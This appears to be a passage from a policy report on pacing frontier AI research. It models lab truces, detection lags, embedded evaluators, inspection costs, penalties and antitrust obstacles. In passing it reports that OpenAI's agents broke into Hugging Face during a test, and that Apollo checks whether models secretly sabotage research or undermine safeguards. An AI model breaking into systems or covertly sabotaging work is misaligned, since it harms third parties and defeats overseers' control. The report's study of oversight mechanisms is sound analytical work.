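A monitor may find every breach but find it too late. In an extension of their model of two firms and a safety threshold, Fudenberg and Koh calculate how much detection delay a truce can survive. A firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed lag, L, until the firm deploys it, and affects profits and risk only from then on. Each firm paces until it sees that the other has raced, then races itself. A firm that cheats gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, and keeps that lead because both firms then race at the same speed.

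If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. At intermediate hazard, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than a limit, L*. (This version of the result also requires the hazard never to exceed a maximum that is itself below the upper cutoff.)

With a constant hazard λ, the value of cheating simplifies to

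B(L) = (1 − e^(−mL))/m + e^(−mL)/n

where m = r − α + βg + λ and n = r − α + β + λ. Here 1/m is the value of racing against a rival that never notices, and 1/n is the value of a race in which both firms take part from the start. A longer lag gives more weight to the first. L* is the lag at which cheating is worth exactly as much as pacing, which is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)).

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, as before, pacing is worth 0.4 and the limit is

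L* = −ln[0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)]/(1.5 + λ)

The figures below are arithmetic from the paper's formula, not results that Fudenberg and Koh report.

| Constant hazard | Pacing | Cheating, no lag | Cheating, lag of 0.2 | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.416 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.357 | 0.386 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.372 | 0.61 |

A detection lag of 0.2 makes cheating worthwhile at a hazard of 0.6 but not at 0.8 or 0.9. A more dangerous race gives each side more reason not to start one by cheating, so the truce can hold even if cheating takes longer to detect.

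The model doesn't fix the length of a time unit. If a unit were one year, the limits at hazards of 0.6 and 0.9 would be about one month and seven months. But a discount rate of 3 would then mean firms value a profit a year away at only 5% of the same profit today, so these figures are better for comparing cases than for setting deadlines.

For an oracle, the lag is the time between the question and a rival learning of it. If the rival learns of it only when a new model appears, the lag includes months of experiments and training. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with access similar to an employee's, could shorten or remove the lag. That works only if the evaluator reports quickly. METR began its study of Anthropic's research on 12 August and published on 5 November, so a finding from the first day would have reached rivals twelve weeks later. With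 a year as the time unit, that would be a lag of 0.23, which is too long at a hazard of 0.6.

The limits may be too generous for questions, because a laboratory could save up answers and use them all at once. Also, a hidden capability is harmless in the model until deployment, but a laboratory's internal experiments with an oracle's answers could be dangerous immediately.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

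In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, with offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving such access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The team still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

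This access could cover the use of models for AI research, but the ban on architecture information leaves a serious gap. Many capability questions are about architecture, so evaluators might not be able to see the entries that matter most.

METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's research speed covers internal use of models much more directly. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish calls it separate from the embedded evaluators. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on how Anthropic used AI. They were estimating how much AI sped up research, not checking whether anyone broke a rule. Still, comparing their estimate with Anthropic's illustrates why inside access matters. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, a released model, gave a speedup of 1.7 times, and Infobae explains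 that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower tasks. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is to test models and assess whether they behave as intended. Neither task includes checking what Anthropic's researchers ask its models.

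Anthropic's planned 14-day wait would be a good first test for the embedded team. The evaluators would mainly need to see when a new model became available, who used it and for what.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors on 16 November. None of them has the task of checking whether OpenAI uses its models to build stronger ones:

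- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will investigate whether models try to undermine their own safeguards or those of their successors.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and then probably test its monitoring systems.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help to monitor and debug training.

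Apollo Research's work comes closest to an outside check on such a commitment, because it includes models in internal use. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team could find that a model had secretly sabotaged a research project, but it would have nothing to report if a researcher openly asked the model for a better training method and got an honest answer.

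Apollo's access is also limited to agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which retells a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. The difference matters for a ban on questions because an evaluator who may look only where the company has agreed can't follow an unexpected lead into another team's logs.

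### Reviews after the July break-in

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Investigators can evidently reconstruct a great deal if the records survive. But the report came more than six weeks after the attack, and it concerned a cybersecurity test rather than the use of models for AI research. METR is now also investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

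This kind of review starts only after something has visibly gone wrong. If a developer asks an oracle how to build stronger AI and gets a useful answer, there is no visible accident to prompt a review.

### The White House accord and state laws

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its November pilot supports this promise, which it describes as agreeing to "independent assessments of our safety controls". On that description, an auditor could approve every safety control without finding out how much AI research the company's models do.

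California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, and to regularly send the state summaries of how they assess those risks. But the developer makes the assessment, and the summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, so a rival can't rely on them. The law also doesn't count faster AI research as a catastrophic risk in itself. Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

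A compulsory audit, as in Illinois's law, can apply to a developer that would rather not let outsiders in. But if the auditor checks the developer's conduct against the developer's own safety framework, it can report a capability question as a breach only if the framework forbids such questions. A laboratory that wants a state audit to support its promise should therefore write the ban into its framework, along with a duty to keep the logs.

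### Who pays, who publishes and who can stop the work

| Arrangement | Does it cover AI research done with models? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of Anthropic's research speed | Yes | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | It can, except for model architecture | METR, after narrower redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | No | Anthropic has to approve |
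| Apollo at OpenAI | Only whether models undermine safeguards | Apollo, but OpenAI can withhold evidence |
| SB 53 | Only catastrophic risks from internal use | The developer publishes its framework; the summaries go to the state |

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. The group is right to worry, because an evaluator with such business could lose far more than the evaluation fee if it reports a breach.

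An evaluator that refuses payment from a company still depends on it for access, so it isn't fully independent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's need for good working relationships with companies affected its judgement calls, including which redactions it contested. METR's harsh review of Anthropic's February report is evidence that it can still publish unwelcome conclusions.

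Outside evaluators' rights to publish have improved quickly. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Anthropic now can't veto the findings of METR's embedded team, though it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. Only evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need approval to publish.

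At OpenAI, Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction on publishing would be an obstacle to enforcing a ban on asking an oracle how to build stronger AI, because an employee's account may be the only evidence of a question that was never logged.

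The laboratories choose their evaluators and can decline to renew a voluntary arrangement. Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's lasts six weeks, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, while a ban on capability questions might have to last for years. The evaluators have the right to inspect and publish, but not to halt a laboratory's research. A commitment should therefore specify in advance what rivals may conclude if a laboratory ends its evaluators' access.

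### Whether inspection exposes secrets

An inspector who reads capability questions and their answers learns what a rival would most like to steal. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key in March that gave paid access to public models. In May, others tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but calls both incidents near-misses.

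Laboratories can reduce this risk by keeping the material on their own premises, so that a hacker who broke into an evaluator's systems would find little. METR's embedded team works on Anthropic's hardware, and OpenAI's protocols include a secure on-site environment. The protocols also include cooling-off periods for assessors, which matter because assessors would still remember what they had read.

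A report on whether a laboratory kept its promise can reveal far less than a report on how its research works. An evaluator could report that a laboratory asked three forbidden questions in June without saying what they were. For sensitive entries, a filter that the evaluator has tested could search the full log inside the laboratory and give the evaluator only a count of forbidden questions.

The drawback is that outsiders must then trust the evaluator's conclusions without seeing the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about verification and auditing before the science can support them, because companies seldom make claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. A promise not to ask is easier to check than a claim that a model is safe, since a log either contains a question or doesn't. But somebody must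 still judge whether a logged question was a capability question, and outsiders can't review that judgement if the question stays secret. A research-model lag would leave the evaluator less to judge.

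## Setting inspection and penalties between rivals

Inspection discourages a laboratory from secretly asking its oracle how to build stronger AI only if its rival is likely to learn of the breach in time and will then respond. The rivals must also pay for the inspection, and neither will pay more than the agreement is worth to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* combines these conditions in a game between two countries, a leader and a follower, and the same calculation applies to two laboratories.

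### The four payoffs

Both sides promise to pause, and each then decides whether to advance in secret. An oracle's owner pauses by asking it no capability questions, and advances by asking them and using the answers.

Gan assumes that surviving is worth 1 to each side and that control over the future is worth another 4. The rivals share control equally unless one gets ahead and the other does not respond. Each side loses 0.8 by advancing and 0.2 by pausing. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither side advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do.

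| Outcome for one side | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and its rival never responds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both sides advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspection, the rivals face a prisoner's dilemma, because each gets a higher payoff by advancing whether the other pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). The numbers are illustrative, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and control.

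Even the order of the payoffs is open to dispute. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) frames the question as whether a better chance of winning outweighs the added risk of catastrophe. If advancing alone carried a risk of catastrophe above 34% instead of 20%, it would be worth less than a joint pause, and the game would be a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states racing towards superintelligence are in a stag hunt, so a treaty would be unlikely to need enforcement. That depends on governments believing the risk is that high, so a treaty designer who isn't sure they do should still plan for enforcement.

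### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

If inspectors find a secret advance in time, the rival restarts its own programme and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. With q as the chance of a timely finding, cheating is no better than complying when

3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q ≤ 2.5, that is, when q ≥ 0.7/2.2, or about 32%

A one-in-three chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating because, compared with complying, a cheat gains 0.7 if it isn't caught in time and loses 1.5 if it is.

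The next step is to turn this chance into a monitoring intensity, m, which is the expected number of findings per month if a party is cheating. Findings arrive at random, so the chance that none arrives during a response window of w months is e^(−mw). With a window of 12 months, deterrence requires

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/12, or about 0.032 findings a month

At that rate, the average wait for a finding is 31 months, much longer than the window, but enough findings come within the window that a rival should expect to lose by cheating.

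Each side gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, and Gan sets each side's loss from monitoring at 27m. The upper limit is therefore 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month, because neither side will accept a loss greater than its gain. This is above the lower limit, so an agreement is possible. At the lower limit, each side loses 0.86 to monitoring but is still 0.64 better off than in a race.

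A laboratory that cheats anyway will still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the most that either side would pay for. Even that maximum gives only a 49% chance of catching the cheating in time. The agreement therefore offers little protection against a rival that miscalculates or values winning more than anybody realised.

### The agreement clock

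The pause freezes both sides' capabilities, but their computing power keeps growing. A secret programme that starts later has more computing power, so it closes the same gap faster. The follower's catch-up time, which sets the response window, therefore shrinks even though the leader's visible lead hasn't changed.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
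|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both sides would rather race than pay for enough inspection. The limits meet at month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months long, though this date depends on several assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
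|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

In the row on safety research, the follower matches the leader's work, and inspectors check that it does. Gan's simulations suggest that this cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the game's 10% risk raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Both sides then gain less from cheating and will do more to prevent it. Laboratories could do something similar by agreeing to ask their oracles the same safety questions.

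If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement does not fail at month 31.8, because so little of the planned pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up, and the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, there is no agreement, because the most monitoring either side will pay for falls to 0.028 findings a month, which is too little to deter cheating even at the start.

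Nobody has measured the real cost in these units. Rodriguez and Cox report that the verification hardware for a proposed deal between the United States and China might add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. If so, money may not be the main obstacle. But checking data centres is different from reading question logs, and Gan's figure leaves out the harm from showing secrets to inspectors.

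The timing is less favourable for closely matched rivals, as leading laboratories may be. In this example, the 4.4-month catch-up time given earlier for a follower with as much computing power as the leader is too short for an agreement to start, but one can start if the cost of monitoring is halved.

If the two rivals are level, a secret advance immediately puts the one that cheats ahead. How long the agreement can hold then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months' progress is enough, the agreement never holds, but if it takes 12 months' progress, the agreement can hold until month 12.4.

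The side with less to gain from the pause is more tempted to cheat. If the leader expected 55% of control after a race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less by cooperating, and the last workable date would move from month 18.9 to 10.8.

### If questions are harder to find than training runs

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that outsiders can find most undisguised data centres with computing power equal to at least 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A facility of that size needs about 10 megawatts and large, distinctive cooling equipment. Smaller facilities are much harder to detect, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from outside. The main estimate rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, the difficulty of finding small facilities matters most for secret questions, which need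 far fewer chips than a frontier training run, as calculated earlier.

If the same spending on inspection finds secret questions less often than secret training runs, the laboratories have to buy proportionately more inspection, which has the same effect as a higher price. The results below apply Gan's formulas to that case. The dates are approximate because they involve interpolating between the paper's published values.

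| Rate of finding secret questions, compared with training runs | Response window needed (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| 80% | 8.6 | 12 |
| 70% | 9.8 | 7 |
| 60% | 11.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 13.8 | Never |

Below about 57%, the agreement fails from the first day. If inspectors found questions at only a tenth of the rate in the example, monitoring would have to cost no more than about a sixth as much.

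The agreement's prospects improve if inspectors can also detect the use of the answers. Deterrence requires an expected 0.383 findings over the whole window, whichever stage of the cheating they come from. Suppose a cheat spends three months collecting answers, when the finding rate is a tenth of normal, and nine months on experiments and training, when the rate is normal. The laboratories then need a normal rate of 0.041 findings a month, which they would still pay for, and the agreement could last until about month 8.

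But a side that cheats with a stock of good answers may also catch up sooner. If those answers cut its catch-up time from 12 months to six, deterrence requires 0.064 findings a month, and neither side would agree to pay for that much inspection. A commitment not to ask capability questions therefore needs inspectors to watch experiments and training too, from the beginning of the pause.

### Whether the rival will respond

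Chip smuggling shows that people may go on cheating even when outsiders discover much of it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence of nearly 300,000 of these, or about 45%, though the share could be much lower because the estimate runs as high as 1.6 million. This is a share of chips, not the chance of catching any one smuggler, and discovery after the chips arrive may not remove the advantage they give.

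In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of detection won't deter a violator who expects to come out ahead even if caught. He considered four kinds of consequence: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further.

In the game, the only consequence is that the injured side restarts, which corresponds to restoration. The threat works only if that side would carry it out. Restarting wins back half of the control if the laboratory survives, which is worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. It also adds 0.6 in development costs and raises the risk to the value of survival by 20 percentage points, a loss of 0.2. The net gain is 0.4, so the injured side is better off restarting.

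With the other numbers unchanged, a laboratory would rather wait than restart once the risk from a two-sided race exceeds about 53%. A rival that knows this can cheat without provoking a restart, however good the inspectors are.

This happens when Gan runs the game with the risks from his main scenario, in which a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. At first the leader wouldn't restart the race, so no agreement can hold. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, so the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, with a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth so little more than a race that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

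Penalties that don't restart the race are therefore especially useful when the race is very dangerous. For example, the laboratories could deposit money with a third party, or agree that a cheat must switch off part of its computing power. The penalty also has to be large enough. If a cheat keeps a payoff of 2.0 after a timely finding, the chance of such a finding must be at least 58% to deter it, and that would take more inspection than the laboratories would pay for. If the rival restarts and a fine reduces the cheat's payoff further, from 1.0 to 0.5, a 26% chance is enough, and the agreement can last almost until month 26.

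Penalties can also increase with each offence. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with such penalties, players who look ahead will cooperate even if the first penalty is light. A light first penalty would suit accidental breaches, such as a safety question whose answer turns out to speed up training, but it is risky for deliberate ones, because a single answer may be worth so much that the cheater never needs to offend again.

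Restarting makes the contest equal again only if the wronged laboratory can catch up on what the cheat has learned. The agreement could require the cheat to hand over the answers it got from the oracle, which would help its rival catch up but would also spread a dangerous method.

### False alarms

Gan assumes that every finding is true, but inspectors of an oracle will make mistakes, because capability questions are hard to define and automatic filters misclassify them. A laboratory that receives a finding therefore has to decide whether to believe it.

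If the rival really is cheating, restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. If the rival is innocent, restarting begins an unnecessary race worth 1.0, while waiting preserves the pause, worth 2.5. With p as the probability that the finding is true, restarting pays when

1.0 > 0.6p + 2.5(1 − p), that is, when p is above about 79%

Reliable accusations are hard to achieve when an agreement works, because cheating is then rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rival cheats, and that inspectors catch 32% of cheats but also accuse 5% of honest laboratories. Only a quarter of their accusations would be true. The injured side would do better to wait, and a rival that expects it to wait has little to fear from inspection. To make 79% of accusations true, inspectors would have to accuse fewer than one honest laboratory in 200.

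A second, independent check could lower the error rate, but it takes time. A month of checking shortens the response window just as a one-month delay in restarting would, so the agreement's last date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8.

The laboratories could instead restart automatically after any finding. This keeps the threat believable, but a false alarm then ends the pause even though no one cheated. If the chance of a false alarm is F, a laboratory's expected gain from the pause falls from 1.5 to 1.5(1 − F). The gain from cheating shrinks in the same proportion, so the 32% needed for deterrence stays the same, but the laboratories will pay for less inspection. The agreement can survive a false-alarm chance of up to 43% at the start of the pause, 20% by month 12 and 3% by month 18.

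Nuclear strategists faced a similar problem. The blog Isegoria describes how a force that can react within fifteen minutes deters well, but faces "an awful choice" when a warning is uncertain. Missiles that can survive an attack reduce the need to act on doubtful warnings. A laboratory could gain some of the same security by keeping computing power and research plans in reserve, so it could take time to check a finding and still restart quickly.

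### How much trust inspection leaves room for

Even with an agreement in force, both sides may race because each expects the other to. At the minimum level of monitoring, a laboratory that pauses while its rival cheats gets a payoff of 1.0 if it finds out in time and 0.6 if it doesn't, or about 0.73 on average. If it also advanced, it would get 1.0. Mutual racing is therefore still an equilibrium, as Gan acknowledges.

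The minimum also leaves no margin for doubt. If the rival complies, cheating and complying are worth the same, so even a slight suspicion that the rival will cheat makes cheating the better choice. More inspection provides a margin. At 0.045 findings a month and a 12-month window, a laboratory does better by complying if it is more than 52% sure that its rival will too. Inspection at that level uses up 1.2 of the 1.5 that each side gains from the pause.

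Adding laboratories can make the agreement harder to afford. If three laboratories each paid separately to monitor the other two, each would pay twice as much as it would with one rival, which would rule out an agreement if the gain per laboratory stayed the same. Sharing one team of inspectors would avoid most of the extra expense. A third laboratory may also change the payoffs, an effect the two-sided game leaves out.

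The game also treats being overtaken as a strategic loss in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still finishes first, at month 39.6. If finishing first were all that mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat. The game suits races in which even a temporary lead is immediately useful, perhaps for attacking a rival's computers or winning over its customers.

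### Pledges with sanctions or penalties for everyone

A regulator could penalise every laboratory that asks capability questions, whether or not it has promised to stop. The Anh Han, who co-wrote the race experiment described earlier, has compared this approach with voluntary pledges in a series of models.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, use much the same race as that experiment. Skipping safety precautions makes a developer s times as fast, and one that always skips them loses everything with probability p. When the final prize is much larger than any earnings along the way, there are three cases:

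- **p below 1 − 1/s:** developers do better on average if they all skip precautions, and they do skip them.
- **p between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s):** they would do better if they all took precautions, but they skip them.
- **p above 1 − 1/(3s):** they take precautions without any penalty.

The first boundary is where s(1 − p) equals 1. When the product is above 1, recklessness benefits the group, because reckless developers earn the prize s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. If skipping precautions makes work 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are 33% and 78%.

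Only the middle case calls for a penalty, and the penalty has to put the prize at risk. In the 2019 model, developers who get caught lose their earnings for that round. In a short race, this penalty doesn't move either boundary, however often developers are caught. A modest fine for each capability question would probably be just as ineffective against a laboratory that expects to win the race by using the answers.

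A regulator that penalises all risk-taking also has to know which case it faces. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) try to avoid this difficulty by letting pairs of developers agree to take precautions. A developer that signs and then breaks the agreement loses speed. One that refuses to sign faces no penalty, but most developers willing to sign also skip precautions when racing against it, so it can't take advantage of their restraint.

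In simulations where developers copy whoever is doing well, developers that openly refuse to sign become common when the risk is low. As the risk rises into the middle range, those that sign, comply and punish cheats come to dominate. Penalties that apply to everyone, including developers that never signed, do worse at both levels. If these penalties are strong and easy to impose, they suppress risk-taking even where it benefits the group. If they are weak, much of the dangerous behaviour continues. The results are similar when an outside institution imposes the penalties.

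Pledges work less well when punishing a cheat also sets back the punisher. If it slows both equally, some developers sign with no intention of complying. Restarting a dangerous race is this kind of punishment, which is another reason to prefer fines or an outside enforcer.

The main attraction of a pledge for oracle owners is that some can sign before they all agree on how dangerous capability questions are. But the 2021 model assumes that partners always see a breach, so a real pledge would still need the inspection calculated above. Both the model and the experiment assume that a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster could ruin everyone, a rule that never penalises refusal would not protect the others from a laboratory that refuses to sign and keeps asking capability questions.

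*Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) suggests that more players may sign if they can later leave without a penalty. Oracle owners would need to give notice before leaving, just as they would before repealing an internal ban. The notice period should be at least as long as the response window, and inspections should continue until it ends.

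## Making agreements among firms and among states

Rivals may know what inspections and penalties an agreement needs and still be unable to sign one. Governments can limit what they do with an oracle if they trust each other enough, but companies that jointly promise to slow down may break competition law.

### What firms could sign

Suppose several laboratories want to limit their use of AI in AI research. They could all adopt Anthropic's planned 14-day wait and make it longer. These terms are only an illustration:

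- No member uses a model for capability research until six months after the model's latest round of training, even if the member rents the model from someone else.
- Each member logs its researchers' requests to models, as well as the requests that models generate themselves, and opens the log to one shared assessor.
- The assessor tells all members about a confirmed breach within two weeks, without revealing the question or the answer.
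- A member that breaks the rule loses a deposit. Until it stops, the others may use models as new as the one it used.
- A member must give a year's notice before leaving.

Under equal waiting periods, a laboratory whose newest model is far better than its last one gives up more than a rival whose models improve slowly. The faster-improving laboratory may therefore ask for something in return.

### The competition-law obstacle

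Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they do any good. A promise among competitors to improve their products more slowly might fall into that class. A criminal conviction can bring a company a fine of $100 million and an executive ten years in prison, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

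Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful has to persuade Congress. The argument for pacing AI is uncomfortably similar to the engineers'.

Authorities have also acted against companies for agreeing to slow technology down. In 1969 the US government sued the big carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and later settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Unlike those agreements, which harmed the public, a pause in AI research might protect it, but the laboratories would have to prove that in court.

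A promise can create legal trouble even without an agreement. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive told investors how the company would set prices if its rival responded in kind. The commission called this an invitation to collude. A laboratory that publicly promises not to ask capability questions as long as its rival also refrains might face the same charge, although conditional promises are the most likely to hold in a prisoner's dilemma.

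The laboratories have several possible ways round the problem:

- They can ask the Justice Department whether it would sue. A favourable letter doesn't stop private lawsuits.
- They can register a joint research venture under a 1984 law, which reduces the damages they might have to pay. This could cover shared safety research, but probably not a promise to do less research.
- The president can sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives the companies a defence against competition claims. The government used this power for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic.
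- Congress can exempt the agreement, or impose the limit by law so that the companies don't need one.

ABC News reports that Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of measures a company can take alone, such as admitting outside evaluators. It is much less clear that companies can agree to a shared limit on speed without waiting, and the safest ways to get one require a willing president or Congress.

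### Whether pacing protects incumbents

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that will keep competitors out. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes sceptics who see the company's warnings as a business strategy. One sceptic, the computer scientist Mark Riedl, mocked the big companies for joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI. Anthropic responded to wider doubts about its intentions by promising to bring governments, researchers and rival companies together to work out whether a coordinated slowdown is possible.

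The suspicion has some basis in theory. In Gan's model of laboratories competing for a prize, a common rule that slows research to a crawl maximises the laboratories' joint value. A competition authority would see a resemblance to a cartel, whose members also get richer by competing less. But in Gan's model most of the gain comes from avoiding a catastrophe, which benefits everyone else too.

It is better to judge the rule by whom it restricts than by the motive behind it. If members may not use their own newest models for capability research, the companies with the best models lose the most and a start-up outside the agreement loses nothing. If they instead forbid customers to use those models for AI research, they hold back only their competitors. Anthropic already restricts its customers in this way, so critics have reason to ask for a rule that limits companies' use of their own newest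 models for capability research.

### The July statement

In July 2026 employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. One version lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the number later passed 1,200, and two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

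The statement warns that automated AI research could advance capabilities faster than people can understand or control them. It says every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the technical and political tools to slow everyone down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but doesn't ask for a pause. American competition law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government to act, so the request itself is legally safe.

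The signatories don't agree on what should come next. The Decoder quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but prefers having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes that the new instruments won't become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps create "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. He would also like labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

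Schulman's reason makes most sense if the laboratories are in a stag hunt. But signing doesn't oblige anyone to refrain, and most of the signatories don't set their companies' policy. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, doubts that important groups will take up pacing until the US or Chinese government treats it as a priority, or at least as a possibility. It also argues that an agreement needs mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust.

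### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Besides admitting outside evaluators, he wants the leading companies to coordinate with help from the United States and other democracies. According to ABC News, he hopes for common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". A government exemption or government-sponsored agreement might also solve the competition-law problem.

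His last step is cooperation with authoritarian governments, especially China's. He thinks they could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and agreeing to a "speed limit" on AI that can develop improved versions of itself would be harder still. Of these, only the speed limit would restrict asking an AI how to build stronger AI.

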